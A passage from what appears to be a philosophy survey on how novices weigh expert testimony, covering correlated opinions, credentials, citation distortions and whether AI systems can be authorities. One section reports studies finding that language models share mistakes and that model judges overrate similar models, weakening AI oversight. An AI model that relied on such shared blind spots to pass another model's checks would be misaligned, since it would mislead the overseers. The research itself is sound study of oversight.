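For ten sources with a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. The table gives the effective number for other cases:

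| Number of sources | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

As the number of sources grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*. If the correlation *r* is 0.5, no number of sources can be worth more than two independent ones. Suppose a single estimate is typically off by 10 percentage points. Averaging ten independent estimates would reduce this to about 3 points, but ten with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it only to about 7. The formula applies to averages, not to how often a majority vote is right.

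### How a novice could learn that experts are independent

A novice cannot work out how correlated two experts' opinions are from one conversation with each, but he can ask how each expert reached an opinion. Goldman describes two ways a second expert could agree with the first and still add support, because in both the second had some chance of noticing if the first was wrong. The second expert might form an opinion without relying on the first, as when two people witness the same event or run separate experiments. Or the second might listen to the first expert's reasons, think of objections the first had never considered, and agree only after answering them.

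The patient can do some things to keep the two doctors' opinions independent. He can ask for a second opinion without revealing the first, and for a new tracing so that a misplaced electrode does not mislead both doctors. He has less control over what they learned in medical school. Barnett gives the example of students who never copy from each other but get the same questions wrong because their teacher explained some topics badly. Weatherson notes that people without the experts' training cannot identify what the experts have in common.

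If Y agrees because X persuaded him, Barnett suggests asking whether a good argument from X was more likely to persuade him than a bad one. If X is charismatic and Y usually gives in to her, both may be about equally likely to persuade him, and his agreement is then little evidence that she is right. A novice may know this about their personalities without understanding their subject. It helps to know that Y has disagreed with X before, but only if he tends to disagree when she is wrong, since someone who answered by rolling a die would also disagree with her at times.

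Goldman thinks that a novice can often presume some independence among scientists, because he can expect them to criticise one another. If almost all of them agree, the novice may be justified in siding with the majority. If they are more evenly divided, he usually knows too little about how reliable and independent each side is to side with the larger one. Someone who believed that scientists form their opinions purely by negotiating with one another, and never because of how the world is, could not treat their agreement as evidence, because on that view they would be no more likely to agree on a true claim than on a false one.

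Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes two kinds of independence. Experts may each decide for themselves, or they may approach a problem from different perspectives. Ten identical experts who decide separately are like one expert who checks the same evidence ten times. Wright values both kinds of independence because each exposes a claim to more criticism before a group accepts it. He adds that experts do not need to be isolated from one another. An expert who hears from a colleague why an alternative must be wrong still decides for herself if she thinks the argument through.

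Conversation of this kind makes experts' opinions more dependent on each other, but it can make their agreement more reliable. Two independent experts from the earlier table both endorse a true claim 64% of the time and a false one 4% of the time, so their agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16. If talking to each other raises the first figure to 80% and leaves the second at 4%, their agreement multiplies the odds by 20. Wright uses this possibility to challenge Finnur Dellsén's proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is always more reliable, other things being equal. Dellsén assumes that more and less autonomous groups are equally likely to agree on a true claim, so any extra agreement in the less autonomous group must be on false ones.

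A field's agreement is good evidence to the extent that its members would have noticed and reported a mistake. It is better evidence if they used different methods and data, and worse if most of them deferred to senior colleagues. A joint statement can also hide doubts. Wright mentions the expert committees that advise the Norwegian and Swedish governments, which often report a consensus. Because people think consensus reports have more influence, members may feel pressure to go along with the rest. A novice who reads that a committee of twelve was unanimous cannot treat this as twelve separate opinions, although the report may still guide him better than one member's opinion.

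### When language models agree

Someone who cannot easily see a second doctor may put the same question to two chatbots, which are built on language models, and feel reassured when they agree. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistakes. They compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, using only the questions that both models had got wrong. Two good models will often agree on right answers, so including those would have made the models look more alike than they are.

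On HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. If models chose among the wrong options at random, two models that were both wrong would pick the same answer a third of the time. On average, they did so 60% of the time. On a second leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of which had ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, they picked the same answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected by chance.

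Models made more of the same mistakes if they came from the same company, were similar in size or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also had more mistakes in common, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these similarities. One pair, from Google and a company called Writer, had no publicly stated connection. Both were wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. They agreed even more often overall, so their shared answers were right about 78% of the time. Either model alone scored roughly the same, so consulting the second would have been almost useless.

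For most pairs, a second model's agreement is worth something, but the 60% figure alone does not determine how much. It also matters how often both models miss the same question. Suppose, as an invented example, that two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly:

| How their mistakes coincide | Both right | Both give the same wrong answer | Chance that a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
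| Independent mistakes, wrong options chosen at random | 64% | 1.3% | 98% |
| Independent mistakes, same wrong option 60% of the time | 64% | 2.4% | 96% |
| Both miss 12% of questions, same wrong option 60% of the time | 72% | 7.2% | 91% |
| Both miss the same 20% of questions, same wrong option 60% of the time | 80% | 12% | 87% |
| One model is a copy of the other | 80% | 20% | 80% |

A user who assumed that the models were independent would be 98% confident in a shared answer. If the models in fact missed all the same questions, he should be only 87% confident. He would be wrong about 13 times in 100, rather than the 2 he expected.

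Some of the matching may come from the questions themselves. If one wrong option is especially tempting, models could choose it for unrelated reasons, as people might. If the official answer is wrong, two models that both answered correctly would count as making the same mistake, and this would affect accurate models most. A tempting wrong option still makes agreement less informative for the user, but an error in the official answers only makes the models look worse than they are.

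Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with people's. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. By the formula for averages, 20 such models would be worth about 1.5 independent ones. This figure is probably too low, because any quirk in the human ratings would show up as an error that all the models share. But even if the true correlation were 0.4, the 20 models would be worth only about 2.3 independent ones.

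In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) likewise found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They extended an earlier measure that corrects for how often models would agree by chance. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would match on 82%. Two equally accurate models that matched on 91% would be halfway between chance and perfect agreement, and would score 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each option.

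Both papers tested older models, such as Llama 3.1 and, in Goel and colleagues' paper, Qwen2.5, so their percentages may not hold for the models of late 2026. Because more accurate models make fewer mistakes, an answer they share may be more likely to be right, even if they share a larger proportion of the mistakes that remain. Users would still be wrong to treat a second model's agreement as independent confirmation.

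The same problem arises when people use one model to mark another's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. A large Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although on a multiple-choice version of the questions the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Kim and colleagues found that judges gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. This was worst for models from the judge's own company, but choosing a judge from a different company did not remove the problem.

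## Does an expert's rank make reliance better founded?

A patient who cannot choose between two cardiologists may ask a professor of cardiology which of them to believe. Hardwig calls this appealing to a "hierarchy of experts" and says the patient has only "extended and refined" his reliance on experts, not escaped it.

The refinement helps the patient because the professor can judge cardiologists in ways he cannot, but the extension adds a risk, since he now has to be right about the professor too. Hardwig is not much worried about a wrong choice, because he assumes that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than a layman's. That may be true, but a patient can still be harmed if the lesser expert sends him for an unnecessary operation.

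### Who rates the experts?

Goldman calls people in the professor's position meta-experts. Few patients meet one, but they do see degrees, licences and job titles, which record what meta-experts once decided, much as benchmarks and audits record how a computer program performed.

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement. He assumes that examiners pass a trainee once she has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and knows, or at least believes, what they take to be the basic facts of the field. A patient can therefore infer from her certificate that she agrees with her examiners about a great deal. This is useful to know if the examiners are mostly right, but astrologers could examine their students just as strictly, and their best graduates would also agree with their teachers.

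American courts have long relied on agreement of this kind. From 1923 to 1993, the governing test allowed them to admit scientific testimony only if the principle behind it was generally accepted in its field. In 1993, the Supreme Court made general acceptance one of four criteria. Another, peer review and publication, also depends on what other experts think.

Goldman classes credentials as *unearned authority*, a term from the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1993). A scientist has unearned authority because of her position, such as a post at a famous university. She has earned authority if colleagues have assessed her work and found it good. Unearned authority can still be deserved, since she may have won the post through excellent work, but people who judge her by her post have not looked at that work.

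Kitcher uses the term "calibration" for how scientists assess their colleagues. In direct calibration, a scientist compares a colleague's claims with her own opinions on the subject. In indirect calibration, she relies on the opinions of other scientists whom she has already calibrated directly. Both methods depend on her own beliefs about the subject, so a novice can use neither. He learns of an expert's authority second-hand and can hardly tell whether it was earned. For example, a patient may know that someone is a professor, but not whether she got the title for her research or for her loyalty to the dean.

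### Anderson's ranking

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more hopeful. She argues that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can judge which scientists to trust. She ranks people who speak about a scientific field in eight steps, from lowest to highest:

1. laypeople
2. people with a first degree in science, or a professional degree in an applied science far removed from the field
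3. scientists with a doctorate in another field
4. scientists with a doctorate in another field whose skills bear on this one, such as a statistician who judges how the field uses statistics
5. scientists with a doctorate in the field
6. scientists who regularly publish peer-reviewed research in the field
7. scientists whose current research other experts in the field widely recognise and build on
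8. leaders of the field, who have advanced theories that won general acceptance, opened up major lines of research or developed standard methods.

A layperson can look up most of this. Citation counts and major grants indicate the seventh step, and major prizes or election to a national academy indicate the eighth. Anderson thinks people's word should generally count for more the higher they rank, and that its weight should rise especially steeply over the last three steps.

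She argues that a novice should consider a scientist's honesty and responsibility as well as rank. Reasons to doubt a scientist's honesty include a conflict of interest, a history of plagiarism or faked data, misleading statistics, and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. She judges responsibility by whether scientists answer to other researchers. They fail this test if they refuse to share data for no good reason, or take their ideas to the press before making their case to experts. Promoting well-known crackpot theories in other fields also counts against them.

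They also fail if they keep repeating a claim after someone has publicly refuted it, without replying to the refutation. Anderson imagines a man who denies that there are any fossils between one species and another. When a palaeontologist describes a series that leads from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, the man repeats his claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that this is no reply. But the man would have passed the test if he had falsely answered that two of the animals were reptiles, so the test catches only people who do not bother to invent an answer.

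Finally, Anderson tells laypeople to check whether trustworthy experts agree, and to suspend judgement if they do not. Laypeople can look for reviews of the research, surveys of experts and statements by scientific academies. She tried this on climate change. The first Google result, a Wikipedia article, led her to a 2004 survey of the research in which 75% of papers endorsed or assumed human-caused climate change, 25% took no position and none rejected it.

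Worsnip objects that Anderson's criteria are largely based on status. He distinguishes the *status* conception of experts, as people whom the public recognises as authorities, from the *reliability* conception, as people with a record of being right. Novices can easily find experts of the first kind, who may not deserve deference, but have trouble finding the reliable ones who do. Worsnip adds that someone who thinks scientific institutions favour researchers who affirm climate change will not be impressed by those researchers' status.

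The objection applies to the eight steps but less to the tests of honesty, which someone could fail at any rank. It also applies to peer review. Anderson infers from the missing dissent that dissenters either did not submit their work to journals or could not meet the journals' standards. A reader who already distrusts the journals will take the same fact as proof that they suppress dissent. As a compromise, Worsnip tentatively suggests treating people with expert status as experts unless there are strong reasons to think them unreliable, which is sensible advice for someone who already trusts the institutions.

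### What an extra rank adds

Examinations can make status a better guide to reliability by keeping incompetent people out. Suppose, in an invented example, that half the people who offer to read heart tracings are competent and read 90% of them correctly, while the other half read only 60% correctly. A patient who chose a reader at random would get a correct reading 75% of the time. If an examining board passes 90% of the competent readers and 20% of the others, then 45 competent and 10 incompetent readers pass out of every 100 candidates. A patient who chose at random among those who passed would get a correct reading about 85% of the time.

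If a second board set its own, equally good examination for those 55, the figure would rise to about 89%. If it only checked the first board's certificate, the figure would stay at 85%, even if the new title sounded more impressive.

Ranks can also put more people between the patient and the evidence. Suppose a researcher reaches a yes-or-no verdict about a drug. A review article reports it, a professor teaches it from the review, and a former student of hers, now the patient's doctor, tells the patient. The researcher is right 95% of the time, and each of the other three steps passes on the verdict correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. The chance of no mistakes is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The patient also hears the truth if there are exactly two mistakes, because the second reverses the first, which brings the total to about 83%. After ten such steps, it would be about 67%. If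 the question had many possible answers, mistakes would seldom cancel, and the patient would be slightly less likely to hear the truth.

This calculation assumes that everyone after the researcher only relays what they heard. The verdict is right 90.5% of the time when it reaches the professor. If she checked it against the original study, correcting half of the false verdicts and wrongly changing 1% of the true ones, her students would hear the truth about 94% of the time. A longer chain can therefore be more reliable than a shorter one if the people added to it check what they pass on.

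Citations suggest that many scholars check their sources less than they should. *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) compared 13 million pairs of sentences, each a claim and a later paper's report of it. When one paper reported a claim inaccurately, later papers that cited both it and the original tended to be even less accurate about the original. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research Using a Dual-Threshold Framework* describes how some authors learn about a study from an intermediate paper but cite only the study. Readers may then not notice that there was an intermediate paper.

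*Reliability of Testimonial Norms in Scientific Communities* (Mayo-Wilson, 2013) uses a mathematical model to examine whom scientists should believe on questions outside their own specialty. In its example, each scientist can test only one kind of pill and has to ask her neighbours in a network about the others. She might ask any neighbour at random, prefer one who studies the pill in question, or ask whoever is fewest steps away from someone who studies it. If all messages are passed on accurately, all three rules eventually lead everyone to the truth, and at about the same speed.

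Following the majority can fail. Three scientists might start out believing that a pill does not work, without knowing anyone who studies it. If each adopts the majority opinion among the people she talks to, and the other two outnumber the rest of them, all three can hold that belief forever.

These results assume unlimited time and experts who are certain to find the truth eventually. Real messages get garbled, and then it matters who talks to whom. In Mayo-Wilson's *Testimonial Norms*, scientists who talk mostly to others in their own field make discoveries faster, but their results spread less accurately. A novice with a question about a pill might therefore do better to ask a junior researcher who works on it than an eminent one who has only heard about it from colleagues.

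### Authority through citation

Citations help to place a scientist on Anderson's seventh step, so the ranking is only as reliable as researchers' citation habits. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Greenberg (2009) traced the citations for one medical claim. Beta amyloid is a protein known for its role in damaging the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers believed that it also builds up in the muscle fibres of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, and injures those fibres. Greenberg found 242 papers that addressed this belief, connected by 675 citations.

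He then used a method like the one search engines use to find authoritative web pages. The ten papers it ranked as most authoritative all supported the claim. Only four contained experimental data on it, and those four came from one laboratory. Two of the four probably reported mostly the same data.

Six other papers contained data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 of them and at most five in each of the others, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres. Yet of the 214 citations to papers with original data, 94% went to the four supportive papers and 6% to the six critical ones. Nobody published a rebuttal of the critical data.

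Authors seem to have passed over the six neglected papers because of what they found, not because of the researchers' standing, since two of the six came from the same laboratory as the four famous papers. When Greenberg altered the network so that authors cited the critical evidence as readily as the supportive evidence, five of the six became authorities too.

Greenberg followed every chain of supportive citations from paper to paper and found that 95% of the chains ran through four review articles by a single research group, none of which contained new data on the claim. Someone who read the claim in thirty papers might have thought thirty scientists were vouching for it, when most were repeating what a few had said. Goldman's formula for dependent agreement implies that such repetition adds support only if the scientists would have been less likely to repeat the claim had it been false.

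Later papers also stated some claims with more certainty than the papers they cited. One paper suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it as showing that the deposits come before other damage. Greenberg found 37 citations supporting statements about this order of events, and nine of them were to papers that did not discuss it.

Greenberg did not test whether the claim about beta amyloid was true. He also studied only one claim, so his figures do not show how often this happens. But other work has found similar citation habits. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A* reports that papers that found harm from bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers that found none. Authors with more authority also received more citations, although a few very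 highly cited papers strongly influenced the results.

*Theory of citing* (2011) used misprints to estimate how often authors copy references from one another, and concluded that most citations to renowned papers are copied. It also describes an earlier study of 148 papers that cited both a well-known book and an article whose title appeared incorrectly in that book. Thirty-four of the papers repeated the error. Authors who copy a reference may still have read the article, but copying makes a high citation count weaker evidence that many experts have examined the work and approved of it.

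### When everyone follows the same results

Even honest and accurate sharing of results can lead a community astray. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) reported computer simulations of scientists who learn from their own experiments and from those of colleagues. In some conditions, the community was more likely to reach the truth when its members knew less about one another's results, though it took longer to do so.

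A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 50% of patients recover on an established treatment and 51% on a new one. Ten doctors each try the new treatment on 1,000 patients, and each gives it up if fewer than half of the patients she knows about recover. If the doctors keep their results to themselves, each has about a 25% chance of wrongly giving it up, but the chance that all ten do so is about one in a million. If they share all their results, they all judge by the same 10,000 patients. The chance that fewer than half of them recover is only about 2%, but if that happens, all ten doctors give up the treatment and nobody collects the data that would show their mistake.

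*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) showed that sharing less helps mainly when the question is hard, either because the two options are nearly equal or because data are scarce. If the new treatment in the example helped 55% of patients, 10,000 shared results would almost never mislead anyone, so the doctors would have no reason to withhold them. Rosenstock and her colleagues also question whether such models can guide real communities at all.

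The models are therefore a poor argument for hiding results, but they do suggest that deferring to rank is risky, at least on hard questions. If everyone in a field looks first to one famous laboratory, an unlucky run of experiments there could put them all off a good idea at once. A few researchers who kept working on the idea would then be useful, even though on average they are less likely to be right than the leaders.

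### Superiority or interdependence

Grundmann's case for preemption, in which an expert's verdict replaces the novice's own reasons, starts from the idea that some people are far more reliable than others. In a 2021 paper, Grundmann attributes this to better evidence and better reasoning, as when Sherlock Holmes draws better conclusions than Watson from the same evidence. Hicks (2023) quotes and criticises that paper in *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy*.

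Hicks starts instead from how much there is to know. He estimates that reading all of Wikipedia would take 143 years of full-time work, so people have to rely on one another to know things. Most people are experts on something, through training or experience, even if only on who is friends with whom at one school. Hicks worries that talk of superior competence easily leads to ranking people by general intelligence. He grants that Grundmann ties superiority to particular fields and that Grundmann's view does not logically imply such a ranking. He also admits that he did not read all of Grundmann's paper carefully.

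Hicks's main example is ACT UP, a group that campaigned for people with AIDS from the late 1980s. The sociologist Steven Epstein has documented how its members objected to drug trials that gave some participants a placebo and barred everyone from taking other medicines. Activists pointed out that people who expected to die would not obey such rules. Some participants shared their pills or secretly took other drugs, which made the results harder to interpret. Several activists taught themselves enough science to argue with the researchers, who eventually gave them a say in planning trials and relaxed some of the rules.

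Most of these activists would have begun on the lowest of Anderson's eight steps, yet they knew something important that people on the highest had missed. Anderson can accept this, because she says that laypeople's situations often give them relevant knowledge and that scientists have no special expertise in value judgements. Grundmann can accept it too, because he makes an exception for evidence the expert lacks.

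Hicks anticipates this reply and says that Grundmann's argument then gives no guidance in such cases, which seems too harsh. Under the exception, activists should press their point about how patients behave, and defer on whether a drug slows the virus unless they know something about that too. The researchers get much less guidance, because they were the ones who lacked evidence and nothing in their superior training showed this.

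Hicks argues that experts must be responsive as well as competent to be trustworthy. He regards the public health authorities as fully competent but not trustworthy, because they did not respond to ACT UP's concerns. An expert's rank is a poor measure of responsiveness. Even Anderson's test of responsibility is mainly about whether scientists respond to other people with relevant expertise, so researchers who ignored their patients might have passed it.

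The history of AIDS also shows that lived experience cannot always replace technical knowledge. Peter Duesberg, a virologist and member of the US National Academy of Sciences, argued for decades that HIV does not cause AIDS. His rank made him sound credible, and patients could not tell from their experience of the illness that he was wrong. A novice would have done better to ignore both his rank and the patients' experience, and notice that nearly all the other researchers who had studied the evidence disagreed with him.

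### When rank is good evidence

Rank should help the heart patient most when it separates a qualified doctor from an unqualified one. The board that licensed his cardiologist tested her on tracings like his, and outsiders have some chance of noticing if the doctors it licenses keep making mistakes. In the fields that Nguyen calls cognitive islands, no outsider could notice such mistakes, and a title shows mainly that existing titleholders approved of the person who holds it.

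The difference between a cardiologist and a professor of cardiology is probably smaller, and may favour the cardiologist. The professor may have earned her professorship for research on mice and read few tracings since. Anderson designed the steep rise in weight over the last three steps for disputes about what research has established, and it suits them. It is less suited to a question about one man's heart. Nor does any rank in cardiology entitle someone to decide how much risk he should accept for a longer life.

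The patient can also ask the professor whether she read the tracing herself or only the cardiologist's letter. If she read only the letter, a junior doctor who reads the tracing without seeing the letter may tell him more.

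## Can an automated system be an expert, an authority or a witness?

In the 1970s, Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on which bacteria were probably causing an infection and which antibiotics to give. It was an "expert system" in the computing sense, with several hundred if-then rules. One rule was that if an organism stains Gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

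The number was a "certainty factor", on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If two rules supported the same conclusion with positive factors *a* and *b*, MYCIN combined them as *a* + *b*(1 − *a*), so 0.6 and 0.5 gave 0.8. This formula makes sense only if the rules draw on separate evidence, for the same reason that a second doctor's agreement is weaker evidence if he copied the first.

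MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To recommend a drug, it had to identify the organism, so it looked for rules that drew conclusions about the organism's identity and tried to establish their conditions, either from other rules or by asking the doctor. Instead of answering, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule MYCIN was trying to apply. Typing HOW displayed the rules that had led to an earlier conclusion. These explanations were a record of the calculation, so a specialist who disagreed with a conclusion could find the rule responsible and change it.

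In a study published in 1979, Victor Yu and his colleagues collected treatment plans for ten patients with meningitis from the computer program MYCIN, five specialists on the Stanford faculty and several less senior people. Eight outside specialists rated the plans without knowing which came from the computer. They found 65% of MYCIN's plans acceptable, compared with 62.5% for the best faculty member and 42.5% for the worst. MYCIN and the best faculty member were only two ratings apart out of 80, which suggests that they were about equally good. Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine use.

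Unlike MYCIN, a language model contains no list of rules for a specialist to read and correct. It works with billions of numbers that its developers set by training it on text. If a user asks why it gave an answer, it generates more text, which may not describe how it arrived at the answer. Using a language model is also far more like talking to a person than using MYCIN was. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that such systems now routinely pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

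### Authority without beliefs

The philosopher Rico Hauswald argues that some AI systems are *artificial epistemic authorities*. Lange explains that philosophers disagree about what an authority must have. Some say it needs beliefs and the ability to communicate reasons. Others, including Hauswald, say it needs only to be better placed than the user to provide reliable knowledge. Christoph Jäger's definition, which Lange favours, adds that the authority must be able and prepared to help the user find out what he wants to know, and that the user must correctly believe this.

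Authority in this sense is relative to a person. Lange contrasts it with expertise, which requires being better informed than most people. A nurse can be an authority for the heart patient without being an expert in cardiology. Similarly, a program that reads tracings could be an authority for the patient but not for his cardiologist.

Lange points out that AI systems already give advice in medicine and finance. It seems clear to him that they serve as authorities, so he concludes that accounts requiring an authority to have beliefs must be mistaken. But a defender of those accounts could just as well conclude that people merely treat the systems as authorities, as people have treated astrologers. A good program differs from an astrologer in its accuracy, which somebody has to establish for each program and each kind of question.

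In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) objects that Hauswald's definition of authority is too broad. As Bell reads it, an authority is anything that indicates the truth strongly enough that one should believe what it indicates. A tree's rings would then be an authority on the tree's age. Bell rejects this result because it reduces authority to reliability.

Jäger's condition that an authority be prepared to help would rule out the tree. But a chatbot is "prepared" only in the sense that its developers have made it available, and a thermometer is available in the same sense. The range of questions a source can address may be a better criterion. We can use tree rings to answer a few fixed questions, whereas a chatbot produces answers to new ones across a whole field. If enough of those answers are true, the chatbot has something like the skill that Goldman requires of an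 expert, even if it has no beliefs.

### Understanding and responsibility

A system that handles new questions well may still not be an expert. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, however accurate their predictions are. Their argument draws on *virtue epistemology*, which explains knowledge by the intellectual qualities of the person who has it. According to the *New Publication* notice from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, the three do grant AI systems a weak kind of authority in certain contexts.

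They propose that a person who successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking forms a "hybrid" agent with it, and that this agent can be both an expert and an authority. A cardiologist might form such an agent with her tracing program if she knows when it tends to go wrong and uses it accordingly, but not if she merely forwards its output. Her patient might be unable to tell which she is doing.

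The importance of understanding depends on what the patient needs. If he only wants to know whether his heartbeat is harmless, a true answer from a program without understanding serves him well. Understanding becomes important in unusual cases, because a cardiologist who knows why a pattern normally signals disease can recognise a patient in whom it doesn't. Part of the practical reason for requiring understanding, then, is that it makes an expert more reliable in cases nobody has tested. A program that kept getting unusual cases right would weaken that reason, though Ferrario and his colleagues could still deny that it was an expert.

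Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, rejects Hauswald's view on other grounds. He argues that language models produce "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk made without any concern for whether it is true, and that they cannot be authorities because they cannot take responsibility for their output. The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because an electrocardiograph provides good evidence without caring about the truth, and a model can too if its developers have trained it in a way that makes true answers much more likely.

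The point about responsibility is harder to dismiss. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) observes that current systems stake no reputation on their claims and that nobody can sanction them as a profession sanctions its members, although people can hold their developers to account. In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen (2023) sees this as a problem for research. Most philosophers who write about scientific collaboration think it needs trust as well as reliance, and that trust is possible only between agents who can answer for what they do. On this view, scientists who depend on an opaque program depend on something they cannot trust.

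Koskinen adds that scientists can make public everything their colleagues need to judge whether a conclusion is valid. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, asks whether "everything" includes an accurate account of the thinking that produced the conclusion. If it does, scientists cannot provide it, because their minds are opaque too. If it doesn't, opacity cannot be what makes AI different. This is a good reply about opacity, since a cardiologist can point to the part of a tracing that worried her but cannot fully explain how she came to recognise it. There is still a difference in responsibility, because a medical board can take away her licence but has no similar power over a program.

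### Reading an instrument

Perhaps we should start by comparing automated systems with instruments rather than experts. On this instrument view, a program that interprets heart tracings belongs in the same category as the electrocardiograph that made them, and a doctor who reads its output isn't taking anyone's word for anything. This fits ordinary usage fairly well. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that people do not usually treat calculators, maps and clocks as authorities in the sense that doctors are, though it adds that many people trust a calculator over their own arithmetic.

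In *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, the French philosopher Eloïse Boisseau (2026) disputes the argument that laypeople may trust an AI system as they trust a human expert because both are partly opaque to them. She denies that experts and AI systems are the same kind of "black box", or that they can be trusted blindly in the same way. In the abstract of her talk *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she also complains that people unscrupulously present such systems as able to "make decisions" or "issue diagnoses".

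Majszak and Sartori (2026) defend the comparison in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*. They say it was only ever meant to prove that AI systems could be sources of epistemic authority and trust, not that they are experts, and they argue that Boisseau's objections fail against this more modest claim. They also think that AI may be a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

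That seems right for chatbots. The user of an ordinary instrument has to know how to interpret it, which is why the patient needs a cardiologist to read his tracing. A chatbot's output is already interpreted, in sentences addressed to him, and he can ask a follow-up question about his tablets.

Calling a system an instrument also does little to explain why anyone should believe its readings. Duede considers deep learning, the technique behind language models and most current image readers. He argues that past success alone cannot justify believing that a deep learning model is reliable, whether it is the success of deep learning in general or of one model on data it has not seen before. People have more than past success to justify trusting a mercury thermometer, because they know why mercury rises in the tube and that the instrument will stop working at about −39 °C, where mercury freezes.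 Nobody has a comparable theory of where a deep learning model will stop working.

### Reliability without transparency

One response is to demand transparency, so that people can see how a model gets from its input to its output. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed an alternative for computer simulations, which they called *computational reliabilism*. It builds on reliabilism, the view that justification comes from dependable processes. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends it to machine learning.

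An opaque program can therefore warrant belief, provided that people can establish its reliability by some means other than inspecting its workings. Durán calls these means *reliability indicators*. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) sorts them into three groups, which a program for reading heart tracings can illustrate:

- Technical robustness depends on how people designed, built and maintained the program. Engineers might check that its verdict does not change when someone scans the same tracing at a slightly different angle.
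- Scientific practice connects the program with established knowledge. Cardiologists might confirm that its verdicts fit what they know about how hearts fail.
- Social processes lead different communities to accept or reject the program. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes these as practices that keep a program's reliability open to challenge and correction, such as public debate and stress-testing.

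*Complementarity*, in the title of that last paper, means that a person and a program do better together than either does alone. The paper proposes counting it as another indicator of reliability, which would give the idea of a hybrid expert some practical content. A hospital could measure whether its cardiologists read tracings better with the program than without it, and better than the program does alone.

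*The epistemic cost of opacity* objects that reliability is not enough for knowledge. It describes a doctor who forms true beliefs from the output of an opaque system and has evidence that the system is reliable. The paper holds that he is merely lucky to be right, because from his perspective the beliefs could easily have been false, and so they are not knowledge.

If this argument worked for every opaque source, it would also imply that most patients cannot learn anything from their doctors. It is more convincing when a program is right because of something incidental to the disease. Suppose a hospital's intensive care unit prints a small mark on its tracings, and a program has learned to report serious disease whenever it finds the mark. The program will often be correct at that hospital, but a change of printer could ruin its accuracy. Durán can reply that such a program is not really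 reliable and that stress-testing should reveal this. The disagreement is then about how thorough the testing has to be before a doctor may rely on the program's results.

A program's reliability also depends on which cases one counts. Suppose developers test a program on 1,000 tracings, of which 900 come from people over 60. It reads 98% of those correctly but only 68% of the other 100. Its overall accuracy is 95%, and a developer could honestly advertise that number. But a patient aged 30 should be only 68% confident in its verdict, if he knows nothing else. Few patients would think to ask for the breakdown, and the developer may never have calculated it.

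### Can a machine be a witness?

People also ask whether a chatbot's output counts as testimony. On most accounts, a speaker testifies only if she intends to communicate something. Bell presumes that current AI systems have no intentions, though he mentions philosophers who are more open to the idea that they might. On the assurance view, which treats telling as a guarantee, a machine would also have to take responsibility for what it tells people.

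Ori Freiman thinks these theories suit human speakers too closely to be of much help with conversational AI. As Bell reports, Freiman (2024) does not claim that machines literally testify. He introduces a separate concept, *AI-testimony*, for an output that meets three conditions:

- It states a claim, or someone can infer a claim from it.
- No human is directly involved in producing it.
- People experience it much as they experience human testimony.

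Bell objects that Freiman's concept of AI-testimony may leave out cases it should cover. A student asks several language models to write an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union, picks one and hands it in as her own. Her professor realises that a machine wrote it, but still learns something about Soviet media from it. The professor seems to have learned this from AI-testimony, but because a human chose the text, it might not meet Freiman's second condition. Freiman could answer that choosing a text is different from producing it. The definition would then cover this case, but not one in which the student had also rewritten a few sentences.

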